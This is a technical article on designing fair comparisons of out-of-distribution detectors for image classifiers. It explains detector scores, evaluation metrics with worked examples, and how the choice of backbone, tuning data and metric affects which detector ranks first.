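# Designing fair large-scale comparisons of out-of-distribution detectors

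## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how one is scored

A classifier for handwritten digits has to label any image as a digit from 0 to 9, even a photograph of a truck, and it may assign that label a high probability. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and then gave it black-and-white photographs and random noise. The network assigned its chosen digit an average probability of 87% on the photographs and 91% on the noise. An out-of-distribution detector is a rule that tries to catch such inputs before anyone acts on the classifier's answer. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with the name.

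For the digit classifier, in-distribution (ID) data are inputs from the same distribution as its training set, meaning more handwritten digits. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data, or outliers, are inputs from any other distribution. Nobody can sample from every other distribution, so an experimenter takes a second dataset, such as photographs, and counts every image in it as an outlier. Photographs are clearly outliers for a digit classifier, but papers disagree about less obvious cases. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses the label to decide, so a blurry dog is still in-distribution for a classifier with a dog class. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2019) treats a known object from an unseen viewpoint as a departure from the training distribution.

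A detector uses the outputs or internal features of a trained network, called the backbone, to compute a score S(x), a single number that should be larger the more unfamiliar the input x is. It flags x as an outlier if S(x) is at least a threshold λ and accepts it otherwise. Many papers instead define the score as a confidence that is high for familiar inputs, which only changes the sign. A post-hoc detector works on a trained backbone without retraining it.

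### The detectors

An image classifier ends in one number per class, the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$. The softmax function converts them to probabilities:

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{i} e^{f_i(x)}}$$

Maximum softmax probability, the detector of Hendrycks and Gimpel, takes the largest of these probabilities and flags the input if it is low. After the 87% this sounds hopeless, but real digits usually get even more than that. In the digit experiment a random photograph looked less familiar than a random digit 95% of the time. (That share is the AUROC, explained below.)

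Maximum logit skips the softmax and uses the largest logit as the score. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, argued for it on backbones with hundreds of classes, where the softmax divides probability among similar classes and an ordinary image ends up with a low maximum. With ten distinct classes they found almost no difference, with an average AUROC of 90.22% for maximum logit and 90.08% for softmax. With 365 scene categories, the averages were 85.8% and 76.0%. Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025) still used maximum logit as the baseline to improve on in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*.

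The energy score pools all the logits, with a temperature T that most people leave at 1:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{i} e^{f_i(x)/T}$$

These three scores are closely related, but they can differ in whether they separate two inputs. Suppose one input has logits 8, 3 and 1, and another has 5, 0 and −2. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, which are the same for both inputs, so both get a score of 0.992. The maximum logits are 8 and 5, and the energies are −8.01 and −5.01. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives a real example in which an ordinary image and an outlier have softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

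Higher energy therefore means an input is more likely to be an outlier, and *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the same convention. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, gives the same formula but wrongly states that outliers usually have lower energy. Reversing the sign in this way would turn an AUROC of 0.9 into 0.1.

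*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, which adds two steps to maximum softmax probability. ODIN first changes every pixel by a tiny amount ε in the direction that raises the softmax score, then divides the logits by a temperature, often a large one such as 1,000. The pixel change tends to raise the scores of ID images more than those of outliers, which makes the two groups easier to separate.

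The Mahalanobis detector works on features, the list of numbers the network computes just before the logits. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) average the training features of each class and estimate one covariance matrix shared by all classes. The score is the distance from the input's features to the nearest class average, with less weight on directions in which features normally vary a lot. Their full version also nudges the input, as ODIN does, and combines distances from several layers using weights learned from validation samples.

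Nearest-neighbour detectors do not assume that each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) scale the features to length one and score an input by its distance to the k-th closest training image, with k = 50 for a ten-class backbone. Shafaei and colleagues had earlier applied nearest neighbours to raw pixels, which requires no backbone.

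One can also train a network directly to distinguish ID training data from a collection of outliers. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) shows that the best possible such network outputs the probability that an input is ID, given the mixture of ID data and outliers used in training. No score can outperform this probability if the test outliers come from the same distribution as the training outliers, but this guarantee doesn't hold if they come from a different one. Outlier Exposure, a variant described in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018), keeps the classifier but fine-tunes it to spread its probabilities evenly over the classes when the input is an outlier.

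### Four metrics on ten inputs

Say a detector gives these scores to five ID and five OOD inputs, with higher meaning more unfamiliar:

| | Scores |
|---|---|
| ID | 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 |
| OOD | 4, 6, 7, 9, 10 |

Measuring accuracy requires a threshold. At 5.5, the detector wrongly flags the ID input with score 8 and misses the outlier with score 4, so it gets 8 of 10 right, or 80%. At 3.5, it also gets 80%, with two false alarms (5 and 8) and no missed outlier. Accuracy doesn't distinguish between these two results, but the difference would matter a great deal to someone running a medical scanner. Accuracy also depends on the proportion of ID inputs to outliers. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that when one class is far more common, always guessing that class gives high accuracy. Shafaei and colleagues do use accuracy, but they equalise the two classes and require each detector to pick its own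 threshold.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids the threshold. It is the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random ID input, with ties counted as half. For m ID scores $s_i$ and n OOD scores $t_j$:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{mn} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \left( \mathbf{1}[t_j > s_i] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[t_j = s_i] \right)$$

This example has 25 pairs of one outlier and one ID input. The outlier with score 4 scores higher than three ID inputs, those with scores 6 and 7 score higher than four each, and those with scores 9 and 10 score higher than all five, so the AUROC is 21/25 = 0.84. Guessing gives 0.5. Only the order of the scores matters. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores, such as taking logarithms, leaves AUROC and FPR95 unchanged.

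FPR95 evaluates a detector at one strict threshold, the one that gets 95% of one class right. It is the share of the other class that the detector gets wrong at that threshold, so lower is better. With five inputs in each class, 95% means all five, since four would be only 80%. Accepting every ID input requires a threshold just above 8, which also accepts the outliers with scores 4, 6 and 7, so FPR95 is 60%. Catching every outlier instead requires a threshold of 4, which wrongly flags the ID inputs with scores 5 and 8, so FPR95 is 40%.

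The same ten scores therefore give two values of FPR95, depending on which class a paper calls positive. AUPR, the area under the curve of precision against recall, has the same ambiguity. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are positive, and recall is the share of positives found so far. If the outliers are positive and we go down the list from the highest score, they appear in places 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7. The precisions at those places are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/7, which average 0.853. If the ID inputs are positive and we go up the list from the lowest score, the precisions are 1/1, 2/2, 3/3, 4/5 and 5/8, which average 0.885.

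| Metric | OOD positive | ID positive |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (threshold 5.5) | 80% | 80% |
| AUROC | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| FPR95 | 40% | 60% |
| AUPR | 0.853 | 0.885 |

Papers differ on whether ID or OOD is the positive class. Liang and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, Liu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues all call ID positive, while the Outlier Exposure paper calls outliers positive. The OpenOOD benchmark, a shared codebase that runs dozens of detectors on the same data, has used both conventions. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) treat ID as positive in *OpenOOD*, and Zhang and colleagues reversed this a version later. FPR95 figures computed under different conventions measure different things and don't belong in one column. The choice also affects how the 95% threshold is set. Anyone can set it from ID data alone if ID is positive, but if OOD is positive, setting it requires outliers,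 and it changes with each new set of them.

AUPR also depends on the ratio of outliers to ID inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues use one outlier for every five ID inputs in their Outlier Exposure experiments. If each ID score in the toy set is copied five times to get that ratio, AUPR with outliers positive drops from 0.853 to 0.631, even though the detector is the same and its AUROC is still 0.84. Arguably, AUPR is meant to capture this effect, since a real system probably sees few outliers and their rarity makes flags less trustworthy. But an AUPR is very hard to interpret unless the ratio and the positive class are reported with it.

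### The two-dataset experiment

The usual experiment uses one source dataset, which defines what counts as in-distribution, and one dataset of outliers. A common pair is CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) as the source and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) as the outliers. Researchers train a backbone to sort CIFAR-10 into its ten classes, run the test images of both datasets through it, record one score per image, and compute the metrics.

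Lee and colleagues did this with a 34-layer ResNet, a common type of image network. They report the share of outliers caught when 95% of ID images pass, and FPR95 is 100 minus that share:

| Detector | FPR95 (%), ID positive | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 67.53 | 89.88 |
| ODIN | 13.45 | 96.65 |
| Mahalanobis, plain | 45.49 | 93.92 |
| Mahalanobis, full version | 3.58 | 99.14 |

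The full Mahalanobis method beats ODIN by a wide margin because it also perturbs the input slightly and combines layers. The Mahalanobis distance alone does worse than ODIN.

These datasets come up again and again, as source or as outliers:

| Dataset | Contents |
|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, 28×28 pixels, greyscale; 60,000 training and 10,000 test images |
| Fashion-MNIST | Clothing in the same format and numbers as MNIST |
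| NotMNIST | Letters in many typefaces, same format as MNIST |
| CIFAR-10 | Colour photographs, 32×32, ten classes of animal and vehicle; 50,000 training and 10,000 test images |
| CIFAR-100 | Same format and numbers, 100 other classes, some of them close to CIFAR-10's (pickup trucks against trucks) |
| SVHN | House-number digits from street photographs, 32×32, colour |
| STL-10 | Colour photographs, 96×96, ten classes, only 13,000 labelled images |
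| ImageNet-1K | About 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 ImageNet classes at 64×64 |
| LSUN, iSUN | Photographs of scenes, which experimenters crop or shrink to 32×32 |
| Places365 | Photographs of scenes in 365 categories |
| Textures | 5,640 images of surfaces and patterns |

For a CIFAR-10 backbone, SVHN is far-OOD because its house numbers look nothing like animals or vehicles. CIFAR-100 is near-OOD because its images have the same format and are the same kind of photograph, but show different objects. Near-OOD inputs are usually harder to detect, and Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that this is also where mistakes could be fatal, as when a diagnostic system is given a case of a new disease that resembles a known one.

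### Choices that can decide the winner

Five years after Lee and colleagues' result, Zhang and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis detector on CIFAR-10 again. Its AUROC was lower than that of plain maximum softmax probability, at 84.20% against 88.03% on near-OOD data and 89.72% against 90.73% on far-OOD data. The version that combines layers did worse still, at 60.43% and 73.90%. The two experiments share little besides the source dataset and the detectors' names, and any of their differences could have changed the ranking.

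A detector's score depends partly on the backbone network. Maximum softmax probability has no constants to tune, yet its FPR95 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, with ID as the positive class each time, is 67.53% in Lee and colleagues' experiment, 48.49% in Liu and colleagues' and 59.66% in Sun and colleagues'. These papers used different networks and training recipes, and the 19-point spread is larger than many of the improvements that papers report. A better classifier doesn't guarantee a better detector. Shafaei and colleagues found that softmax and ODIN both did better on average with VGG, an older network design, than with ResNet, although ResNets are generally better image classifiers.

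A detector's score can also depend on the data used to tune it. Liang and colleagues chose ODIN's temperature from ten values and its nudge from 21. For each outlier dataset, they picked the combination with the lowest FPR95 on 1,000 images from that same dataset. On one CIFAR-10 backbone, ODIN tuned this way had an FPR95 of 4.3%, compared with 34.7% for plain softmax. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where the tuning outliers and the test outliers share no classes, ODIN does worse than softmax on CIFAR-10, with a near-OOD AUROC of 82.87% against 88.03%. These results don't show that tuning caused the whole reversal, because the backbone and the outliers also changed, and Liang and colleagues reported that the choice of tuning outliers seemed unimportant. Still, a detector tuned on samples of the test outliers has an advantage that it won't have in use. For this reason, Shafaei and colleagues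 use a third dataset and always test on outliers other than the ones they tuned on.

Changing the test data can reverse the ranking of detectors even on the same backbone. Among the six detectors that Sun and colleagues compared on CIFAR-10 without contrastive training (a different way to train the features), Mahalanobis has the best FPR95 on SVHN (house numbers), 9.24%, and the worst on LSUN (scenes), 67.73%. Papers that each tested on only one of these datasets would therefore reach opposite conclusions about it. Averaging over several datasets helps, but the result still depends on which datasets are chosen. With a backbone for 200 ImageNet classes, Zhang and colleagues find that softmax beats nearest neighbours on near-OOD data, 83.34% to 81.57%, but loses on far-OOD data, 90.13% to 93.16%.

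The number of training runs matters because backbones trained with the same recipe but different random seeds give different scores. Over three runs on CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis has a mean near-OOD AUROC of 84.20% with a standard deviation of 2.40 points, and ODIN has a mean of 82.87% with a standard deviation of 1.85 points. The 1.33-point gap is smaller than either standard deviation, so a single run could easily have put ODIN ahead. The first version of OpenOOD reported a single run.

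Finally, the choice of metric can change which detector ranks higher. Liu and colleagues compared energy with softmax on one CIFAR-10 backbone and the same test images, so only the score differs. On SVHN, energy is better on FPR95, where lower is better (35.59% against 48.49%), but slightly worse on AUROC (90.96% against 91.89%) and AUPR (97.64% against 98.27%). Averaged over their six outlier datasets, energy improves FPR95 by 18 points, the figure in the paper's abstract, and AUROC by one point. The metrics can disagree because FPR95 depends only on the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, while AUROC depends on the whole ranking.

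## Separating the detector from the classifier it watches

The same detector can get very different scores on different backbones, so a fair comparison has to separate the detector's effect on the score from the network's. It also has to specify what the detector is for, because spotting unfamiliar inputs and spotting the classifier's mistakes are overlapping but different tasks, and a detector built for one can score poorly on the other.

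### The reject function

Shafaei and colleagues named their evaluation procedure OD-test. It treats a detector as a reject function,

$$r : \mathcal{X} \to \{0, 1\}$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of possible inputs. An output of 0 accepts the input as a sample from the source distribution, and an output of 1 rejects it. Any detector score becomes a reject function once it has a threshold.

This definition includes neither the classifier's answer nor the correct label, so a detector doesn't have to use the classifier at all. OD-test includes some detectors that don't, such as nearest neighbours on raw pixels and autoencoders (networks that learn to compress and rebuild the training images, and often rebuild unfamiliar ones badly). A system could also legitimately classify with one network and detect outliers with another.

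Abstention has the same two outputs but a different aim. If an abstaining classifier receives a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and c for declining to answer, its best policy is to decline whenever the probability of being wrong exceeds c. This rule depends on both the classifier and the data, and a better classifier should decline less often. Developers choose the classifier and its reject rule together for one fixed distribution, so Shafaei and colleagues warn that the rule may not reject an input from another distribution.

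Suppose we have a CIFAR-10 classifier, together with an ideal version of each rule that always makes the right decision by its own standard:

| Input | Classifier's answer | Ideal OOD detector | Ideal abstention rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test photo of a cat | "Dog" (wrong) | Accept | Reject |
| Blurred photo of a dog | "Dog" (right) | Depends on the definition of OOD | Accept |
| Photo of a bicycle, an unseen class | Any of the ten classes (wrong) | Reject | Reject |
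| Random noise | Any of the ten classes (wrong) | Reject | Reject |

The two rules give the same result for the bicycle and the noise, because a CIFAR-10 classifier has no right answer for either. A real abstention rule can still fail here if the classifier is confident about noise, as Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier was. The two rules differ on the cat. An OOD detector that rejects this photo raises a false alarm, even though it also prevents a mistake.

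The blurred dog is a harder case. Under a strict reading of OD-test's definition, a detector should reject it if the training photographs were all sharp, but Zhang and colleagues go by the label and would accept it. They call the setting with such altered images full-spectrum detection, and test it by adding three sets of images to the ImageNet test images: ImageNet-C (15 types of corruption at five strengths), ImageNet-R (the same objects in other styles) and ImageNet-V2 (a newly collected sample). All of these count as ID, and the outliers stay the same.

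Most detectors do much worse in the full-spectrum setting, with near-OOD AUROC falling by more than 10% on ImageNet-1K. Maximum softmax probability drops from 76.02% to 60.79% on near-OOD data and from 85.23% to 72.32% on far-OOD data. MOS, a method that retrains the network to use groups of related classes, drops only from 72.85% to 66.17% on near-OOD data, so it scores below maximum softmax probability in the standard test but above it in the full-spectrum test.

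This drop may not count against softmax, because ID accuracy also falls, from 76.18% to 54.35%, so the classifier is wrong about many of the altered images. An abstention rule would be right to reject those, yet full-spectrum AUROC treats every rejection of an altered image as a false alarm. No metric can determine whether a detector should accept or reject the blurred dog, so researchers should state their answer before choosing datasets.

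### One backbone for every detector

For each source dataset, Shafaei and colleagues trained two standard image networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and reused them for every detector that depends on a classifier. These detectors include maximum softmax probability, ODIN and ScoreSVM (a support vector machine that separates in-distribution inputs from outliers using their logits). Because they share the same trained networks, any difference in their performance must come from how they use them.

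They also tried to give the detectors equal access to data. The networks trained on mirrored copies of most images, so the nearest-neighbour detectors got those copies too. The other detectors use the ID validation images for tuning, so the binary classifier that learns directly to separate ID images from outliers got them as extra training data.

FD-Shifts, a benchmark from Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, shows what can happen without a shared backbone. One of its detectors was a Mahalanobis detector with strong published results on a vision transformer (ViT) pretrained on ImageNet. Most of the others ran on a smaller convolutional network (CNN). To avoid giving Mahalanobis credit for the transformer, Jaeger and colleagues ran softmax on both networks. Their metric, AURC, is the error rate among accepted answers, averaged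 over all thresholds, so lower is better. On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images they found:

| Detector | Backbone | AURC × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | CNN | 5.62 |
| Mahalanobis | ViT | 1.48 |
| Maximum softmax probability | ViT | 0.95 |

Softmax is better than Mahalanobis on the same network, but someone who saw only the top two rows would conclude that Mahalanobis is almost four times as good.

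Detectors that share a network can still be compared unfairly. Jaeger and colleagues found that when a network is very confident, 32-bit arithmetic rounds many softmax probabilities to exactly 1, which erases the order among them. On the CIFAR-10 transformer, computing softmax in 64-bit arithmetic raised the softmax score's AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones from 85.85% to 94.90%. Maximum logit avoids this problem because it doesn't compute the softmax, so a paper could easily report a nine-point improvement over softmax that is due to rounding.

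OD-test used two shared networks, VGG and ResNet, so its results can show how much detectors depend on the network. Softmax, ODIN and ScoreSVM all did better on average with VGG, though ODIN was less sensitive to the choice. Neither softmax nor ODIN did better with VGG on every source dataset. ResNet had the higher mean classification accuracy, 95.05% against 91.84%. Shafaei and colleagues concluded that better image classification did not, on average, bring better outlier detection.

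Their own accuracy figures support this conclusion only weakly. They measured accuracy on the source datasets' training portions, most of which the networks had already learned from, so the figures are a poor guide to accuracy on new images. ResNet's lead also comes entirely from Tiny ImageNet, where it scored 89.59% and VGG scored 69.71%. Over the other five datasets, VGG averages 96.27% and ResNet 96.15%.

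Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence. Two vision transformers classified ImageNet-1K more accurately than ResNet-50 (about 81% against 76.18%) but did not clearly improve OOD detection. ASH and ReAct, which modify the network's activations before scoring, were the two best detectors on ResNet-50 but did much worse on the transformers, while a variant of Mahalanobis did much better on the transformers than on ResNet-50.

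Comparing detectors on one shared backbone shows only which is better on that backbone. Rankings also change with the training recipe and the random seed, so an experimenter should run every detector on each of several backbones.

### Detectors that cannot share a backbone

Some detectors need their own network. Density models are the clearest case, since they learn how probable each image is under the source distribution and contain no classifier. OD-test included one, PixelCNN++, which predicts an image pixel by pixel. Its developers had trained it on CIFAR-10 for five days on eight GPUs. Shafaei and colleagues shrank the larger images of Tiny ImageNet and STL-10 to 32 pixels wide to make training feasible. Their autoencoder experiments suggested that shrinking the images makes the problem easier, but PixelCNN++ still did worse than random guessing in some settings.

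OpenOOD v1.5 leaves out such generative detectors, partly because they need specialised networks and training. This makes its comparison cleaner, but its rankings cover only detectors built around a classifier. OD-test's definition is not limited to these detectors. A density model can share the training images, data splits and test outliers with the other detectors.

OD-test's DeepEnsemble averages the predictions of five separately trained networks, so it takes five times as much computation to train and run as a single network of the same size. MC-Dropout imitates an ensemble by running one network several times with random units switched off. In OD-test, it ran the shared VGG network seven times per input and did better than DeepEnsemble. It had no ResNet version because the standard ResNet has no dropout layers. A useful control for an ensemble is plain softmax averaged over the same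 number of ordinary networks, which separates the benefit of the method from the benefit of having more networks.

Methods that retrain the classifier can change how well it does its original job. Zhang and colleagues list these methods separately from post-hoc detectors and report ID accuracy beside AUROC. Some of their CIFAR-10 results are:

| Method | Near-OOD AUROC (%) | ID accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
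| Softmax, standard backbone | 88.03 | 95.06 |
| Nearest neighbours, standard backbone | 90.64 | 95.06 |
| RotPred (also learns to recognise rotations) | 92.68 | 95.35 |
| Outlier Exposure | 94.82 | 94.63 |
| CSI (contrastive training) | 89.51 | 91.16 |

CSI beats standard softmax by about 1.5 points of AUROC, but its classifier makes almost 80% more mistakes. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy is 61.60%, compared with 77.25% for the standard network. Few users would accept that trade, and a table that reports only AUROC would not show it.

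Retraining can also damage a classifier in ways that accuracy on clean test images doesn't show. In this table, Outlier Exposure seems to lower accuracy by less than half a point. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with the same collection of outliers and tested it on altered images of the ten known classes. It was more than 10% less accurate on these images than a normally trained network. This is a plausible side effect of teaching a network to be uncertain about a wide range of images. A comparison that includes retraining methods should therefore also report accuracy on altered images.

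Running a plain detector on the retrained network also helps. Jaeger and colleagues did this for Deep Gamblers, a training method that produces its own confidence score. On ordinary CIFAR-100 test images, that score had an AURC of 89.8 (times 1,000, as before). Softmax averaged over MC-Dropout runs had an AURC of 66.3 on the retrained network and 67.0 on a normally trained one. Deep Gamblers training barely changed the softmax result, and its own score was much worse.

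Detectors also differ in how much time and memory they need. Softmax needs one forward pass, while ODIN needs two forward passes and a backward one. Zhang and colleagues timed detectors on batches of 200 ImageNet images with the same ResNet-50 and GPU. Softmax, maximum logit and ReAct added little or nothing to the normal running time, but some others, including nearest neighbours and RotPred, took orders of magnitude longer. Nearest neighbours also has to keep the training features in memory. This matters less with a small training set, and Shafaei and colleagues note that searching raw pixels can even be faster than a forward pass if the reference images fit in GPU memory. These differences are easiest to judge if a paper reports time and memory per input, measured on the same hardware.

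### Checking whether a detector only finds errors

Even on a shared backbone, a detector may do little more than recognise inputs that are difficult for the classifier. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, introduced a simple check for this. They split the ID test images into those the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong, then compute the AUROC of each group against the same outliers. A detector that responds to unfamiliarity should do well on both groups.

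They applied this check to 20 post-hoc detectors on 396 classifiers, many of which they had deliberately trained on incorrect labels. Most of the detectors were poor at separating misclassified ID images from outliers.

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, repeated the check on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. One of the three detectors they highlight, GRAM, measures how features vary together in many layers and compares the result with the range seen in training.

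| Detector | Correct ID against OOD (%) | Incorrect ID against OOD (%) | Correct against incorrect ID (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 90.72 | 67.70 | 84.75 |
| Nearest neighbours | 89.13 | 83.96 | 63.15 |
| GRAM | 89.67 | 89.66 | 50.03 |

Softmax is the best of the three when the classifier is right and by far the worst when it is wrong. This is because softmax separates correct predictions from incorrect ones well (last column), so it gives misclassified ID images scores similar to those of outliers. GRAM's scores contain almost no information about whether the classifier is right.

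These figures also show how the classifier's accuracy gets into an ordinary AUROC. AUROC is an average over pairs of one ID input and one outlier, so if a is the share of ID inputs that the classifier gets right,

$$\text{AUROC} = a \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}} + (1 - a) \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{incorrect}}$$

With a = 0.76, about the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, this gives 85.2% for softmax, 87.9% for nearest neighbours and 89.7% for GRAM. If the split figures stayed the same while accuracy rose, softmax would overtake nearest neighbours at about 91% accuracy and GRAM at about 95%. The split figures wouldn't stay exactly the same in practice, but a more accurate classifier can move softmax up the ranking without making it better at recognising outliers.

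A detector can have equal figures for the two groups and still be poor, since random scores would produce 50% for both. GRAM does well in Krumpl and colleagues' average, which gives a quarter of the weight to synthetic images and another quarter to MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, both very unlike ImageNet. In Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet-1K benchmark, which uses none of these images, GRAM gets 61.70% on near-OOD data and 79.71% on far-OOD data, below softmax on both.

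The check needs no extra training, only labels for the ID test images. All detectors have to use the same classifier's mistakes, because otherwise each would be tested on a different pair of groups. The number of mistakes should appear beside the result. With 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 95% accuracy, the incorrect group has only about 450 images, so its AUROC is much less certain than the correct group's.

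### The case for judging detection together with the task

Jaeger and colleagues object to separating detection from the classification task. Papers on OOD detection usually begin by saying that classifiers fail silently on unfamiliar data and that users need a warning, but their experiments measure how well a detector recognizes inputs from another dataset. Suppose a classifier tells apes from bears. If it correctly labels an ape of a breed missing from its training set, a warning has no value. A warning would be very valuable if the classifier called an ordinary bear an ape, but OOD evaluation rewards the detector for not flagging the image.

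A detector that gives a low score to every input the classifier gets right, and the same high score to every misclassified ID image and every outlier, would be a perfect warning system. With a classifier that is 76% accurate, the formula above gives this detector an OOD AUROC of 0.76 × 1 + 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.88, so an OOD leaderboard could rank it below a detector that misses most of the classifier's errors.

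FD-Shifts instead scores detectors on whether they catch wrong answers, on ordinary test images, corrupted images, new varieties of known classes and entirely new classes. None of the published methods it tested beat the softmax baselines across this range. Detectors from OOD research had an advantage mainly on new classes that were very different from the training data. Results for one transformer trained on CIFAR-100 show the pattern, though not perfectly (AURC × 1,000, lower is better):

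| Test inputs | Softmax | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-100 images | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 images | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 255 | 222 |
| New classes from SVHN | 456 | 470 |

A joint score is also useful when a method changes the classifier. ConfidNet, which trains an extra component to estimate confidence, separated right from wrong answers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 better than softmax with MC-Dropout did. But MC-Dropout made the classifier more accurate, so there were fewer errors to detect. AURC depends on both accuracy and separation, and MC-Dropout scored better on it, with 5.23 against 5.32 on CIFAR-10 and 67.0 against 72.7 on CIFAR-100 (lower is better).

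AURC has a flaw of its own, which Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, set out to fix. It divides the number of accepted errors by the number of accepted answers, so an error among the most confident answers counts very heavily. Their alternative, AUGRC, divides by the number of all inputs, and they interpret it as the average risk of an undetected failure. Suppose a classifier gives five answers, one of them wrong, and we average over the five possible cut-offs:

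| Position of the wrong answer, from most confident | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.457 | 0.20 |
| 2nd | 0.257 | 0.16 |
| 3rd | 0.157 | 0.12 |
| 4th | 0.090 | 0.08 |
| 5th | 0.040 | 0.04 |

Moving the error down one place always improves AUGRC by 0.04, but it improves AURC by 0.20 at the top of the list and by 0.05 at the bottom. Traub and colleagues found that using AUGRC instead of AURC substantially changed the ranking of detectors on five of six real datasets.

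A joint score is the better measure, as Jaeger and colleagues argue, if a detector's only purpose is to stop a particular classifier from giving wrong answers. But Shafaei and colleagues mention other uses, such as choosing new training data or deciding when a model needs adapting to a new setting, where it matters whether an input is unfamiliar or merely difficult. A joint score also makes it harder to see why one system beats another. Even Jaeger and colleagues fix the network and its training where they can, and when they test new classes, they remove misclassified ID images so that these errors don't obscure the result. With AUROC, that removal would leave only the "correct ID" column of Krumpl and colleagues' figures, in which softmax comes first instead of last.

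Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, used both AURC and AUGRC and still found that the best detectors for misclassified images differed from the best for outliers. Simple probability scores were best at finding misclassified images on both CNNs and transformers. For outliers on CNNs, detectors that used the margin between classes were best when the outliers were similar to the source data, and detectors based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the outliers grew more distant. On transformers, most of the best outlier detectors measured how poorly a simplified model of the training features reproduces an input's features. For a system built around a classifier, it therefore makes sense to report OOD detection and error detection side by side.

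### Whether common detectors measure the right thing

Li and colleagues accept that detecting a change of distribution can be a sensible goal, but argue that a classifier trained only on ID classes is the wrong tool for it. Softmax and similar scores measure uncertainty about which known label to assign, while Mahalanobis and similar scores measure distance from the training features, and an outlier can look normal on both.

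In one experiment, a network trained on CIFAR-10's airplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. The network had never needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, and its features for the two overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis detector got an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. Uncertainty scores also make the opposite error, flagging familiar images as outliers. Some ImageNet photographs show several objects and have more than one valid label, which makes a classifier uncertain for good reason. Separating these photographs from a set of outliers called ImageNet-OOD gave an AUROC of only about 0.6.

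Li and colleagues find the usual remedies inadequate. Ensembles and related methods estimate how uncertain the model is because of limited training data, but this uncertainty shrinks as ID data accumulates, whether or not outliers exist. Adding an "anything else" class works only if the training outliers resemble the ones that turn up later. They acknowledge that larger models and broader pretraining help. But when they trained a linear classifier on real examples of both ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD, using features from a very large pretrained network, its error was still over 5%. They call this error irreducible for any detector that uses those features.

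That last claim seems too strong. A non-linear rule might still work on features where a linear classifier fails, and detectors such as GRAM also use earlier layers, which may keep information that the final features have lost. A detector can also be useful even if it measures the wrong quantity. On ImageNet-1K, with an ordinary classifier, ASH reaches an AUROC of 95.74% on Zhang and colleagues' far-OOD data. It reaches only 78.17% on near-OOD data, however, where detectors should have the most trouble according to Li and colleagues' argument.

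Li and colleagues want detectors to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. This probability depends on what the outliers look like, which is usually unknown in advance. They also show that even a perfect model of the ID data may not be the best detector. In their example, ID inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and outliers follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A model that knows the ID distribution exactly flags inputs far from 0 in either direction and gets an AUROC of about 0.855. A badly wrong model that places the ID mean far below 0 gives higher outlier scores to larger inputs and gets 0.921, the best possible result.

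If the outliers instead have a mean of −2, the accurate model still gets 0.855, but the wrong one falls to 0.079, far worse than guessing. The wrong model scored higher in the first comparison only because its error happened to suit those outliers, and an experiment with a single outlier dataset could not have revealed this.

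## Tuning on one outlier dataset and testing on another

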